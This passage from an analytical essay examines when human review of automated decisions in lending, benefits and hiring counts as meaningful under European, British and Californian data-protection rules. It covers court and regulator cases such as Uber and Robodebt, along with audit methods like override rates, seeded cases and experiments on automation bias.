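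Even a competent reviewer may find it hard to defend a judgment that contradicts an algorithm's score. In another Dutch example, an assessor concludes after an interview that an applicant lacks leadership qualities, then sees that an algorithm gave the applicant a 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. The assessor may start to doubt a sound impression because it is harder to explain than the score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore wants reviewers to be trained to justify both accepting and rejecting an output.

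### Information beyond the system's inputs

The regulators' lists conflict most clearly over what the reviewer must consider. The ICO refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", so a reviewer could meet its standard by reading only what the system used. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to be able to judge whether other information matters. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated.

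Both regulators give an example about an employee who is late for work. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags repeated lateness and an HR manager reviews its data before issuing a warning, which the ICO considers meaningful involvement. In the Dutch example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in later than colleagues, and the assessor notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. A manager who looked only at the clocking-in records could satisfy the ICO's example but would not learn about the appointment.

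The Dutch approach is closer to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, in which the reviewer considers "other factors". It also makes more sense for credit and benefits. If a lender's form has no field for parental leave, a loan officer could study every figure behind the score and still not learn why the applicant's income fell.

California's position is less clear. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say "necessary" instead of "relevant", arguing that reviewing all relevant information might be impossible. *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to comments, says that the agency kept "relevant" but that a reviewer does not have to analyse "all" information. The Working Party asks reviewers to consider *all the relevant data*. The two standards may differ little in practice, since neither requires reviewers to read irrelevant documents, but a Californian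 business can more easily defend what its reviewer left out.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, that people bring their own biases to additional facts, and that a request for more documents can burden the person concerned. The EDPS recommends that the screen mask sensitive data that isn't strictly necessary for the review. For example, a caseworker checking someone's rent may have no reason to see their medical history. A sensible arrangement would show the caseworker the facts relevant to most cases and let them request others when something looks odd.

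An agency may say that caseworkers can open the whole file even though the documents are in a separate archive that hardly anyone uses. A regulator can sit beside a caseworker to see which documents they open before deciding, and check whether they can correct a wrong entry. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, where a person would quickly recognise a misplaced comma. Spotting the error helps the claimant only if the caseworker can correct the figure or disregard it.

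### Time

To show how a reviewer can lack time, the AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute, which leaves less than five minutes for each report. Even a highly qualified reviewer with full authority could not assess the reports at that rate.

The same arithmetic works for a benefits agency. Suppose its system proposes stopping 240 payments a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The agency needs 80 hours of review a day, or 14 caseworkers who each spend six hours on it. If it has only four, they can properly review 72 cases a day, and the other 168 must either wait or be rushed. A regulator can discover this from staffing figures before it opens any claimant's file.

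It is hard to establish how long a proper review takes. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal length because it depends on the decision, and suggests doing several trial runs with reviewers to estimate it. Allowing enough time on average isn't sufficient, because a complicated file may need an hour. The EDPS asks whether each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and whether other tasks interrupt the reviews.

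Letting employees take as long as they need has little effect if their targets require them to finish quickly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the figures differed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that employees in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

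The British draft does not list time as a separate criterion, and California decided against adding it. Commenters had asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency replied that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources.

That is a reasonable reading, since nobody can analyse a file without time to read it. An explicit condition is still easier to enforce. Under the Spanish list, a regulator can object to the workload itself, while a Californian regulator would have to argue that the workload made analysis impossible. Businesses also get clearer warning from an explicit rule when they decide how many reviewers to hire.

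### Freedom from penalty

A reviewer who has the power to disagree may not use it if they expect trouble for doing so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

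According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One adviser also recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check any corrections and that staff would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely went against the algorithm, but fear was probably not the only reason, because they also had heavy workloads and little guidance.

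Records of when reviewers disagree with an algorithm could help regulators find errors in the system, but they could also help managers find employees who cause extra work. The EDPS asks institutions to record and analyse all overrides, and respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested letting reviewers register their disagreement with an algorithm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm.

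If a loan officer must write a paragraph to reverse a refusal but can confirm one with a click, the bank has made it harder to disagree, even if nobody ever threatens the officer. The bank could reduce this effect by asking for a short reason in both cases. This would take more time, which the bank would have to allow for in the officer's workload.

Careless reviewers can still face consequences under this condition. The Dutch draft says an organisation shouldn't punish a reviewer for making a mistake, but must be able to assess the quality of reviews and respond to incorrect decisions. The line between punishing a mistake and responding to it is hard to draw. A regulator could compare how the organisation treated employees who wrongly overrode the system with how it treated those who wrongly confirmed its output. If only the first group had to explain themselves, it would be safer for a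 caseworker to agree with the system.

Pressure can also come from the organisation's interests. In one Dutch example, an intermediary who handles claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and the assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The AEPD mentions limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and reluctance to question a system the organisation has invested in. Bonus rules, internal targets and instructions from managers are better evidence of whether reviewers can decide freely than a policy that guarantees their independence.

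### Timing before the effect

A reviewer has to be involved early enough to change what happens to the person. The AEPD notes that some automated decisions, such as whether someone may board a flight, take effect too quickly for a reviewer to do anything. The ICO notes that automatically freezing a bank account for suspected fraud can be a significant decision in itself. If an employee examines the account the next morning, the customer has already been unable to use it overnight.

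A regulator can test whether the reviewer has the power to decide by checking whether the account or payment changed before or after the reviewer decided. A bank may describe a frozen account as "pending review", which suggests that nobody has decided yet, although the customer has already lost access to the money.

Involvement can also come too early. Under the ICO's draft, designing the system does not count, because designers can't influence a particular person's case. Entering the data is not enough either if the system then makes the decision. This is somewhat at odds with the Dutch view that earlier involvement can be more meaningful than a check at the end. In the housing-benefit example, a caseworker who resolved the conflict between two income figures would do much more than enter data. A British agency would still be safer if the same caseworker also approved the outcome.

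### Applying the conditions to one reviewer

Suppose a benefits system finds two adults registered at one address. It flags the claimant as having an undeclared partner and recommends stopping the payment, but the second adult is a lodger. The agency gives the regulator a set of policies, and the regulator spends a day with the caseworkers.

| Condition | The agency's evidence | What the regulator finds | Met? |
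|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A job description that allows caseworkers to reject any proposal | A test rejection works and the payment continues | Yes |
| Competence | Certificates from a one-day course | Caseworkers can explain the flag and name innocent reasons for a shared address | Yes |
| Information | Permission to open the whole file | The lodger's rental contract is in an archive that takes ten minutes to search | Only if there is time |
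| Time | A policy that sets no limit per case | Each caseworker handles 90 cases in six hours, or one every four minutes | No |
| Freedom from penalty | A written promise of independence | Managers question caseworkers about rejected proposals but never about approved ones | Doubtful |
| Timing | A rule that a caseworker reviews each case before the letter goes out | The system stops the payment the night before the review | No |

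The caseworker could reject the proposal and would know what to look for, but finding the contract takes longer than the time available for the whole case. A regulator who checked only authority, competence and access to the file might have approved the process. Averaging the conditions would be misleading because they depend on each other, and authority and competence do not make up for a payment that stopped before anyone reviewed the case.

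If the agency kept paying until the review was complete, that would solve the timing problem, but caseworkers would still have too little time. The Spanish list covers that shortage directly. The ICO could find that caseworkers failed to take the relevant data into account, and a Californian regulator reviewing a similar process at a private lender could find that they had not analysed it. The three lists would therefore probably lead to the same result for this process, though for different reasons. The results are more likely to differ for a caseworker who has plenty of time but is allowed to consider only the data that the system used.

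### Low-scoring job applicants

The ICO's 2026 review examined whether people were meaningfully involved in decisions at more than 30 British employers that used automated recruitment tools. The tools analysed written applications and skills tests, then gave each candidate a suitability score. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice, although most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who would advance.

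Managers weighed up the best candidates' profiles and answers, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to review lower-scoring candidates. They rubber-stamped some rejections and did not intervene at all in others. Employers could not consistently show how they had stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

In the ICO's case study, a manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. These rejections are solely automated, even though the manager has the information and nothing in the case study suggests a lack of authority. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

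The ICO noted that people help design and configure the scoring models, but it did not consider this enough, for the same reason that its draft guidance excludes designers. It told employers either to involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's case or to be open that the decisions are automated and apply the statutory safeguards. A survey by the background-checking platform Zinc, which the ICO cites, found that 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals automated rejections entirely.

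The legal reasoning also applies to credit and benefits because the British articles do not distinguish between job applicants, borrowers and claimants. A loan officer who reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones is in the same position as the hiring manager, and so is a benefits caseworker who reads unusual claims carefully and approves the other proposed refusals in bulk.

The ICO's findings about behaviour apply less readily to lending and benefits. An employer with one vacancy must reject almost everybody, so it has a practical reason to start with the highest scores. A lender can approve every applicant who meets its standards, and a benefits agency must decide each claim on its legal merits. Their employees may therefore have more reason to look at low scorers, but they may also handle more cases a day. The review gives regulators a good reason to ask how banks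 handle low-scoring applicants, but it does not show how often loan officers rubber-stamp refusals.

### Token review and no review at all

Two earlier cases about ride-hailing companies show how a court can examine what reviewers did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not.

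The appeal court looked for evidence that the employees' role was more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained their qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the deactivations. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. In a parallel case, it ordered another company, Ola, to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

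The Amsterdam court held Uber responsible for the lack of evidence, since Uber knew what its employees had done. The Austrian court that ruled on the job-seeker algorithm in 2025 took almost the opposite approach, relying on the lack of signs that counsellors would follow the score uncritically. The Amsterdam approach is much more useful to an affected driver or claimant, who can't see what happens in the company's office.

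In its later case against Uber, the Dutch regulator found no human involvement in the decisions at all. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. In August 2026, the regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL, the French regulator that had received the complaints, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in its announcement *Automated decisions* (2026). The phrase refers to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

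Uber disputes important parts of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to challenge suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

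These replies address different questions. If an employee decided every permanent deactivation, either the regulator's finding on those cases would be wrong or the dispute would be about whether the employee's part was meaningful. That a suspension was short is relevant to how seriously it affected the driver, but doesn't show that a person took part in it. Drivers who can challenge a suspension can get a review afterwards. The number of drivers is relevant to the size of the fine.

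Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a European Data Protection Board notice of 8 October 2026. The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

For lenders and benefits agencies, the fine is most relevant to automatic suspensions. A benefits system that stops a payment overnight for suspected fraud resembles the temporary deactivations, since the claimant loses income before any employee acts. The 2023 judgment is a better precedent for cases where a caseworker approves the stop after reading a one-line summary.

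Dutch authorities face similar demands for proof. In a letter of 8 August, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan under which risk selection would have significant consequences only after meaningful human involvement. The Dutch tax service, the Belastingdienst, listed three concerns the regulator had raised about its selection tools, including that human involvement after selection was not always meaningful, or that the service had not yet been able to show that it was. An agency that does review its cases can therefore still have a problem if it cannot show how it reviews them.

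### Do the same conditions apply to review on request?

The Working Party's standards for reviewing a decision on request resemble its standards for human involvement before the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the components of its tool are also relevant to this later review, although it did not write the tool for that purpose. Some respondents to its consultation asked about this. The Spanish post deals with whether a decision was automated, and the British criteria define involvement before a decision, so neither directly sets a standard for the later review.

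Most of the same conditions apply when a person reviews a decision on request. A bank employee reviewing a refused loan needs authority to grant it, enough knowledge to question the score, and time to read the application. The information condition is stricter, because the applicant may now have explained something that no form asked about, and an employee who sees only the original score cannot take that explanation into account.

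Whether the reviewer can disagree without being penalized may matter even more. A loan officer who grants a loan after the bank has refused it acknowledges that the bank made a mistake, and managers may welcome this less than an officer preventing the mistake by disagreeing with the score before the refusal. A regulator could check whether the reviewer reports to the person responsible for the automated system, and whether the bank counts successful challenges against anyone's performance.

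The timing condition cannot apply unchanged because the decision has already taken effect, so the test becomes how quickly the review is completed. If a claimant's rent is due at the end of the month, a careful review that finishes two weeks later may be too late to prevent arrears, even if the agency then pays everything it owes.

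## What review records can and cannot prove

A caseworker with enough authority, time and information can still approve every proposal without reading the file. To check for this, an auditor usually starts with what the agency's software records automatically, such as who opened a claim, when, which documents they viewed and what they typed. These records can prove some failures, but they are much weaker evidence that a reviewer assessed the cases properly.

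Review records are still better evidence than an organisation's own description of its reviews. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the ICO's recruitment review might have given similar answers, since most thought their managers made the decisions.

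According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to its letter asking for a plan, the Dutch tax service told the regulator that a person was involved in more than three quarters of over 100 selection tools. Nobody was involved in almost 15%, and for a few tools the service did not know. The regulator replied that the service still had to assess whether the involvement was meaningful.

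### What an auditor can measure

The override rate is the easiest figure to calculate, but an auditor should separate overrides that help applicants from those that hurt them. If a lender's system proposes 700 approvals and 300 refusals, and loan officers override 24 of these proposals, the override rate is 2.4%. If 22 of those overrides turn approvals into refusals, the officers have overridden 3.1% of the proposed approvals but only 0.7% of the proposed refusals. The review has then helped only two of the 300 applicants the system proposed to refuse.

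Overrides can also differ between groups of applicants. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, respondents to the Dutch consultation warned of "selective automation bias", in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people but relies on human judgment for another.

Time stamps are most informative when the interval between them is very short. If a caseworker opened a 40-page file for the first time and approved the refusal eight seconds later, they did not read the file in that time. A gap of 20 minutes proves little, because the caseworker may have been on the telephone. The auditor should also ask whether staff read documents on paper or in another program, because the log would not record that reading.

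A record of which documents the caseworker opened has the same weakness. It can show that nobody opened the lodger's rental contract before stopping the payment, but not that someone who opened it understood it. The order of events helps, because a caseworker who opens the contract after clicking "approve" is probably completing the file rather than assessing it.

Written reasons can be stronger evidence if they contain information the system did not supply. "Second adult is a lodger, contract dated 3 May" shows that the caseworker found a relevant fact, whereas "Reviewed and agreed", pasted into 300 files, shows only that someone filled in the field. Many organisations will have recorded better reasons for overriding the system than for confirming its decisions, but most complaints will come from people whose refusals a reviewer confirmed.

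An auditor can compare reviewers fairly only if the agency assigns cases at random, because otherwise one person may get the difficult files. If ten caseworkers each review 500 randomly assigned claims and the team overrides 2.3% of all proposals, the average is 11 or 12 overrides per caseworker. If they all worked the same way, each would usually override between 5 and 18, and the probability that a particular caseworker would override none would be about one in 100,000.

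If one caseworker had 40 overrides, far more than their colleagues, an auditor would notice but would not yet know why. The caseworker might be careless, or might be the only one on the team who reads the files. The ICO's *Human review*, a page of its AI audit toolkit, recommends having a way to re-review or overturn decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer".

### Routine agreement

The ICO published Binns and Gallo's blog post *Automated Decision Making* in 2019, while it was developing its approach to auditing AI. According to a summary by the legal blog Data Protection Report, the post called for regular monitoring reports to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions may then count as solely automated.

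This is a sensible way to use the override rate. If reviewers routinely agree with the system, that is a reason to ask for more evidence, and an organisation that has no such evidence bears the consequences. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach when Uber could not adequately explain what its risk team had done.

In its later texts, the ICO asks for records but sets no minimum rate of disagreement. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* requires organisations to keep a record of all decisions made by an AI system. The record should include whether the person affected contested the decision and whether the organisation changed it as a result. Organisations should analyse these records and consider amending the system if they regularly have to change its decisions. In its toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log review decisions, including what reviewers considered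 before deciding, and to log overrides with reasons.

In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO says organisations should record how a person was involved in a decision, but it does not mention an override rate. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the draft was still not final in August.

In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter called the draft the clearest available signal of the regulator's thinking. A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

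The Dutch draft is more specific about the override rate. It describes monitoring how often reviewers reject an output as a simple method that can be "a starting point for further investigation". *Data Subject Rights*, from the financial free zone Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), similarly recommends analysing how often reviewers accept or reject outputs. Neither the ICO nor the Dutch regulator says what rate would be too low, and there is a good mathematical reason not to.

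### Two offices with the same override rate

An override rate depends on three other rates. The system's error rate, *e*, is the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of *correct* recommendations that reviewers reject. Together they give:

**override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f**

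The first part counts the errors that reviewers catch, and the second counts the correct recommendations that they spoil. Two benefits offices with very different reviewers can arrive at almost the same total, as this example with 10,000 claims each shows:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate (*e*) | 2% | 10% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 90% | 18% |
| False-override rate (*f*) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
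| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors corrected | 180 | 180 |
| **Errors missed** | **20** | **820** |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 49 | 45 |
| All overrides | 229 | 225 |
| **Override rate** | **2.29%** | **2.25%** |

Reviewers in Office A catch most errors, while those in Office B miss most of them. An auditor who saw only the override rates could not tell the offices apart, because a difference of four overrides in 10,000 claims could easily arise by chance.

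The override rate is more useful once the auditor knows how often the system is wrong. Experienced staff could estimate this by deciding a random sample of claims again from the original documents. If they found an error rate of 10% in Office B, its reviewers could have caught at most 225 of about 1,000 errors, or about 22.5%, even if every override was correct. The same calculation sets no useful limit for Office A, which had more overrides than errors.

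Records of review on request can also reveal errors that reviewers missed. If Office B re-examines the decisions people have challenged and finds 60 that were wrong on the evidence already in the file, its reviewers missed at least 60 errors, so their detection rate is at most 225 out of 285, or 79%. Office A could not have produced this result, because its reviewers missed only 20 errors. This method probably understates the number of missed errors, since many people who receive wrong decisions never challenge them.

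A high override rate does not prove careful review. A reviewer who rejected one in five recommendations at random would override 20% of them however often the system was wrong. If the system was wrong in 100 of 1,000 claims, this reviewer would correct 20 errors and create 180 new ones.

Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) argued in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* that if an organisation expects a system to outperform people, routine disagreement with it is "at best arbitrary and at worst, harmful". They concluded that the law therefore seems to imply that such a system is always solely automated.

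By this formula, review reduces the number of wrong decisions whenever reviewers correct more errors than they create, that is, when *e·d* is greater than *(1 − e)·f*. Office A's system is right 98% of the time, but its reviewers correct 180 errors and create only 49. They can do this if they have information that the system lacks. The argument of Veale and colleagues is stronger for reviewers who have only the information the system had.

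An override target would make matters worse. If managers told Office B to reach 5%, its staff could comply by rejecting another 275 recommendations at random. On average, about 23 of these rejections would correct an error and 252 would create one. An override rate can also be low because staff are afraid to disagree, as some were at the Polish job centres.

### Seeded cases

An auditor can measure the detection rate directly by placing *seeded cases*, which are test cases with a known wrong recommendation, among a reviewer's ordinary work. For example, the auditor might take closed benefit claims whose facts are settled, change the names, attach a wrong recommendation to each and add them to the queue. The share that reviewers correct is an estimate of the detection rate, *d*.

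If reviewers catch 12 of 60 seeded errors, their estimated detection rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. That is enough to reject a claim that they catch 90% of errors, as in Office A, but not to tell whether they catch 15% or 30%. If they caught errors at the same rate in a larger sample, 48 of 240, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%.

The same test is much less informative about individuals. If ten caseworkers share the 60 cases, each gets six. Someone who normally catches half of all errors would miss all six about one time in 64, so an agency should not discipline anyone on that basis.

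The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. Most caseworkers would notice a monthly rent of €85,000 caused by a misplaced comma. In the housing-benefit example, nobody at the approval step could notice that March's pay included wages from an earlier year, because the screen did not show the payslip. A detection rate of zero for such errors would show that the caseworkers' review could not correct them, but not that the caseworkers were careless. The auditor should therefore plant the kinds of errors the system makes in practice and report the results for each kind separately.

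Regulators call a similar exercise "mystery shopping". In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says an organisation may repeatedly introduce misleading data or outputs to check that reviewers detect the errors. The ICO's toolkit lists mystery shopping only among the "options to consider". In the ICO's wording, the organisation provides misleading information *if the reviewer disagrees with the AI*. Taken literally, that would be a useful test of whether reviewers stand by their own judgment under pressure, but it would not measure how many errors they notice.

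Reviewers may recognise the test cases, perhaps because the files contain no old letters or all arrive on the same morning. They will then take more care with those files than with real ones, and the measured detection rate will be too high. An agency can tell staff that it plants test cases without revealing which ones. Telling them is fairer and may make them more careful with every file, although the effect may not last if the tests stop. The Dutch draft notes that how an organisation conducts and explains monitoring can help keep staff from becoming afraid to question the algorithm.

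The most serious risk is that a seeded case affects a real person. If the auditor plants 60 errors in live claims and reviewers catch only 12, 48 people could lose their payments because of a test. The agency should use fictitious or closed claims instead, with a marker that the payment system can detect but reviewers cannot see. It should also run a dummy claim to check that the system stops before it sends a letter or changes a payment. Afterwards, it needs to remove the seeded cases from its ordinary statistics, since 60 extra errors could distort a small office's override rate.

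### Deciding before seeing the output

The Dutch draft suggests another test of whether there is enough room for human discretion. An assessor makes several decisions before seeing the algorithm's recommendations, and the organisation then compares the two. Whether reviewers should always decide first is a separate question of process design.

Suppose caseworkers decide 200 closed claims without seeing the system's recommendations and disagree with the system on 24, or 12%. If the same caseworkers override only 2% of recommendations in their ordinary work, seeing the recommendation first probably discourages them from disagreeing. The comparison is fair only if the claims are similar and the caseworkers have about as much time as usual.

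The auditor can then reveal the system's recommendations and let the caseworkers change their decisions. Suppose they switch to the system's answer in 18 of the 24 claims, and a careful check shows that the system was right in 10 of those. In those 10, the caseworkers corrected their own mistakes with the system's help. In the other eight, they replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, which would be consistent with automation bias.

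This test can underestimate the system's usual influence. People who have just written down an answer may be reluctant to give it up, while in ordinary work they may never form an independent view. Caseworkers also know they are in a test, so they may read more thoroughly than usual.

### Different recommendations for the same file

Neither of these tests directly measures how much a recommendation influences the decision. An auditor can measure this by giving two reviewers the same file but opposite recommendations. If the auditor assigns the recommendations at random, a consistent difference in the reviewers' decisions must come from the recommendations, because the facts are identical.

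A bank could try this with 200 closed loan applications. Two officers review each application, one with a red light and the other with a green light. If officers refuse 176 applications when the light is red (88%) and 36 when it is green (18%), changing the light changes the refusal rate by 70 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly seven points. The difference would be about zero if officers ignored the light and 100 points if they always followed it.

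This gives a possible numerical meaning to "draws strongly", the CJEU's phrase in the SCHUFA judgment. The test could also distinguish the two banks that each refuse 19 out of 20 low-scoring applicants. If the auditor showed officers the same files with high scores, refusals would fall sharply at the bank whose officers follow the score but hardly change at the bank whose officers assess the applicants' finances first.

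A court would still have to choose the threshold. A difference of 70 points looks strong and one of 5 looks weak, but statistics cannot determine whether 30 is enough. Some reliance on a sound score is also reasonable, because it contains useful information about the applicant. The average difference also depends on which files are included. If any officer would refuse half of them, it will be small even if the light determines the outcome of every borderline case.

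A measured figure could also help agencies explain their decisions. Veale and colleagues point to a French law that requires agencies to tell people affected by certain algorithmic administrative decisions how, and how much, the algorithm contributed. An agency that has tested its caseworkers could answer with evidence, at least for that type of claim.

The British and Dutch regulators treat these records and tests quite differently:

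| Record or test | ICO | Dutch regulator's consultation draft |
|---|---|---|
| Record of how a person took part | Organisations should keep one, under the draft guidance | Organisations should document the process and the degree of involvement |
| Override rate | The audit toolkit expects a log of overrides with reasons | A simple method and a starting point |
| Time per case | The toolkit expects manageable caseloads but sets no measure | A question for those who design the review |
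| Seeded cases | An option to consider | Suggested |
| Deciding first | Not in the toolkit's section on human review | Suggested |
| Different recommendations for the same file | Not in the toolkit's section on human review | Not in the draft |

Neither regulator requires any of the last three tests, and the last is only a proposal. A regulator could still ask for one when a bank relies on its override rate to prove that its officers assessed the applications, especially if the bank has no other evidence.

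### When nobody knows the right answer

A detection rate has a clear meaning only if the auditor knows which recommendations were wrong. In benefits, the law often provides an answer once somebody has established the facts, but that can be hard. Experienced caseworkers might read the same file and disagree about whether two adults are a couple. An auditor should have more than one expert assess such files independently and leave out those on which the experts disagree, which limits the test to the clearer cases.

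Mistakes are harder to identify in credit decisions, because whether a refusal was wrong may depend on whether the applicant would have repaid, and nobody can observe that for someone who never got the loan. If an officer overrides 20 refusals and three of the borrowers default, the bank can see that three of the overrides were mistakes and 17 were not. But if a colleague confirms 280 refusals, the bank can't tell how many were mistakes, because it never learns which of those applicants would have repaid.

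A bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off. This would cost the bank money, and some borrowers could end up with debts they cannot afford.

Records from risk selection have a similar gap, because they usually cover only the files that the system selected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised the tax service to use a random sample as a reference. The service could then check whether its tools select a particular group more often than chance would. It must also be able to show that selecting by risk helps it find more violations than random sampling alone would.

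The Dutch draft also suggests mixing random files with the selected ones so that reviewers cannot blindly trust the selection. If caseworkers do not know which files were selected, the flag cannot influence what they find, and an auditor can compare their findings in the two groups. This also tests for errors of omission, where a caseworker overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out. Seeded cases with wrong recommendations mostly test for the opposite error, acting on bad advice.

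For loans, an auditor can avoid predicting repayment by planting only factual errors. A test case could repeat the mistake of the German system that recorded a man with a severance payment as having no income. The auditor would count the error as detected if the officer corrected the income or sent the application for manual assessment. The officer could still reject the loan, since the man might have other debts, but would have to notice that the red light was based on a false fact.

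## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

A test case with a planted error can show that a loan officer accepted a wrong recommendation, but not why. The officer may have trusted the system, run out of time, or noticed the error and kept quiet. A regulator needs to know the reason, because a lighter workload would help an officer who is short of time but not one who is afraid to disagree. Experiments can help identify the reason, since researchers control what reviewers see and know what is wrong with the recommendations.

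### Bankers and a discriminatory system

The experiment closest to bank lending comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy would correct a system that discriminated by gender and nationality.

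The applicants were 528 members of the public. Each borrowed 100 units of an experimental currency, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much of the 300 to pay back. They also spent five minutes doing sums. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of system to predict performance from an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The discriminatory kind also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

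Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The human resources staff chose whom to hire for the sums. Both groups earned more if their chosen applicants performed well. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third used the fair system and a third used the discriminatory one. Those with a system saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers warned users of the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

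Human oversight did not correct the discrimination. Professionals who used the discriminatory system were less likely to choose Italians, and they followed its advice as readily as their colleagues followed the fair system's. The professionals also rated the two systems as equally fair.

The result for gender is less clear. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, and those who used the fair system showed no such preference. According to the conference paper, the discriminatory system reversed the preference, so that professionals discriminated against women. In one passage, the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes the overall change only as less discrimination against men, and it reports a reversal among male professionals.

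Even when a system strongly favored one applicant, these reviewers chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit that ran the study, first reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The EU Policy Lab (2025) later stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. The two findings are compatible because the reviewers gave both systems the same small amount of weight.

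A biased recommendation can do harm even when reviewers give it little weight. Suppose a bank chooses between two equally good applicants, one German and one Italian, in each of 1,000 pairs, and its system always recommends the German. If loan officers follow the system 55% of the time, they lend to 550 Germans and 450 Italians. Their 45% override rate would look like strong independent judgment in an audit, even though the Italians received 100 fewer loans than equally good German applicants.

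The professionals also overrode good advice. Bankers who decided alone got back about 109 units for every 100 they lent, which was no better than choosing at random. Bankers who had a system's advice did about equally well. If they had always followed it, they would have got back about 120 units with the discriminatory system and 115 with the fair one. These last two figures may overstate how well the systems perform, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of applicants.

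Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion* rather than automation bias, meaning that they tended to reject the algorithm's advice even when it was better than their own judgment. That conclusion describes how often they disagreed with the system, but it mattered more to the applicants that the disagreements did not target the system's discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much professionals said they had relied on the system and how often they followed it. A regulator can interview loan officers to find out whether they understand the score, but should not treat the officers' own estimates of its influence as evidence.

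The experiment is a limited model of bank lending. The loans were tiny, the professionals chose between two strangers instead of approving or refusing an application, and they would not have to justify their choice later. They also saw only the characteristics that the discriminatory system used, and could not check a payslip or telephone the applicant. The study is therefore most relevant to reviewers who have only the information the system uses.

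### Judging a score without knowing whether it is right

Two earlier American experiments help explain why reviewers override the wrong cases. For their 2019 paper *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited laypeople through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default on real loans from the company Lending Club, and another 1,156 to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it.

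Each person made 40 predictions between 0% and 100%. Green and Chen scored each one as follows, where *p* is the prediction and *o* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not:

**accuracy score = 1 − (p − o)²**

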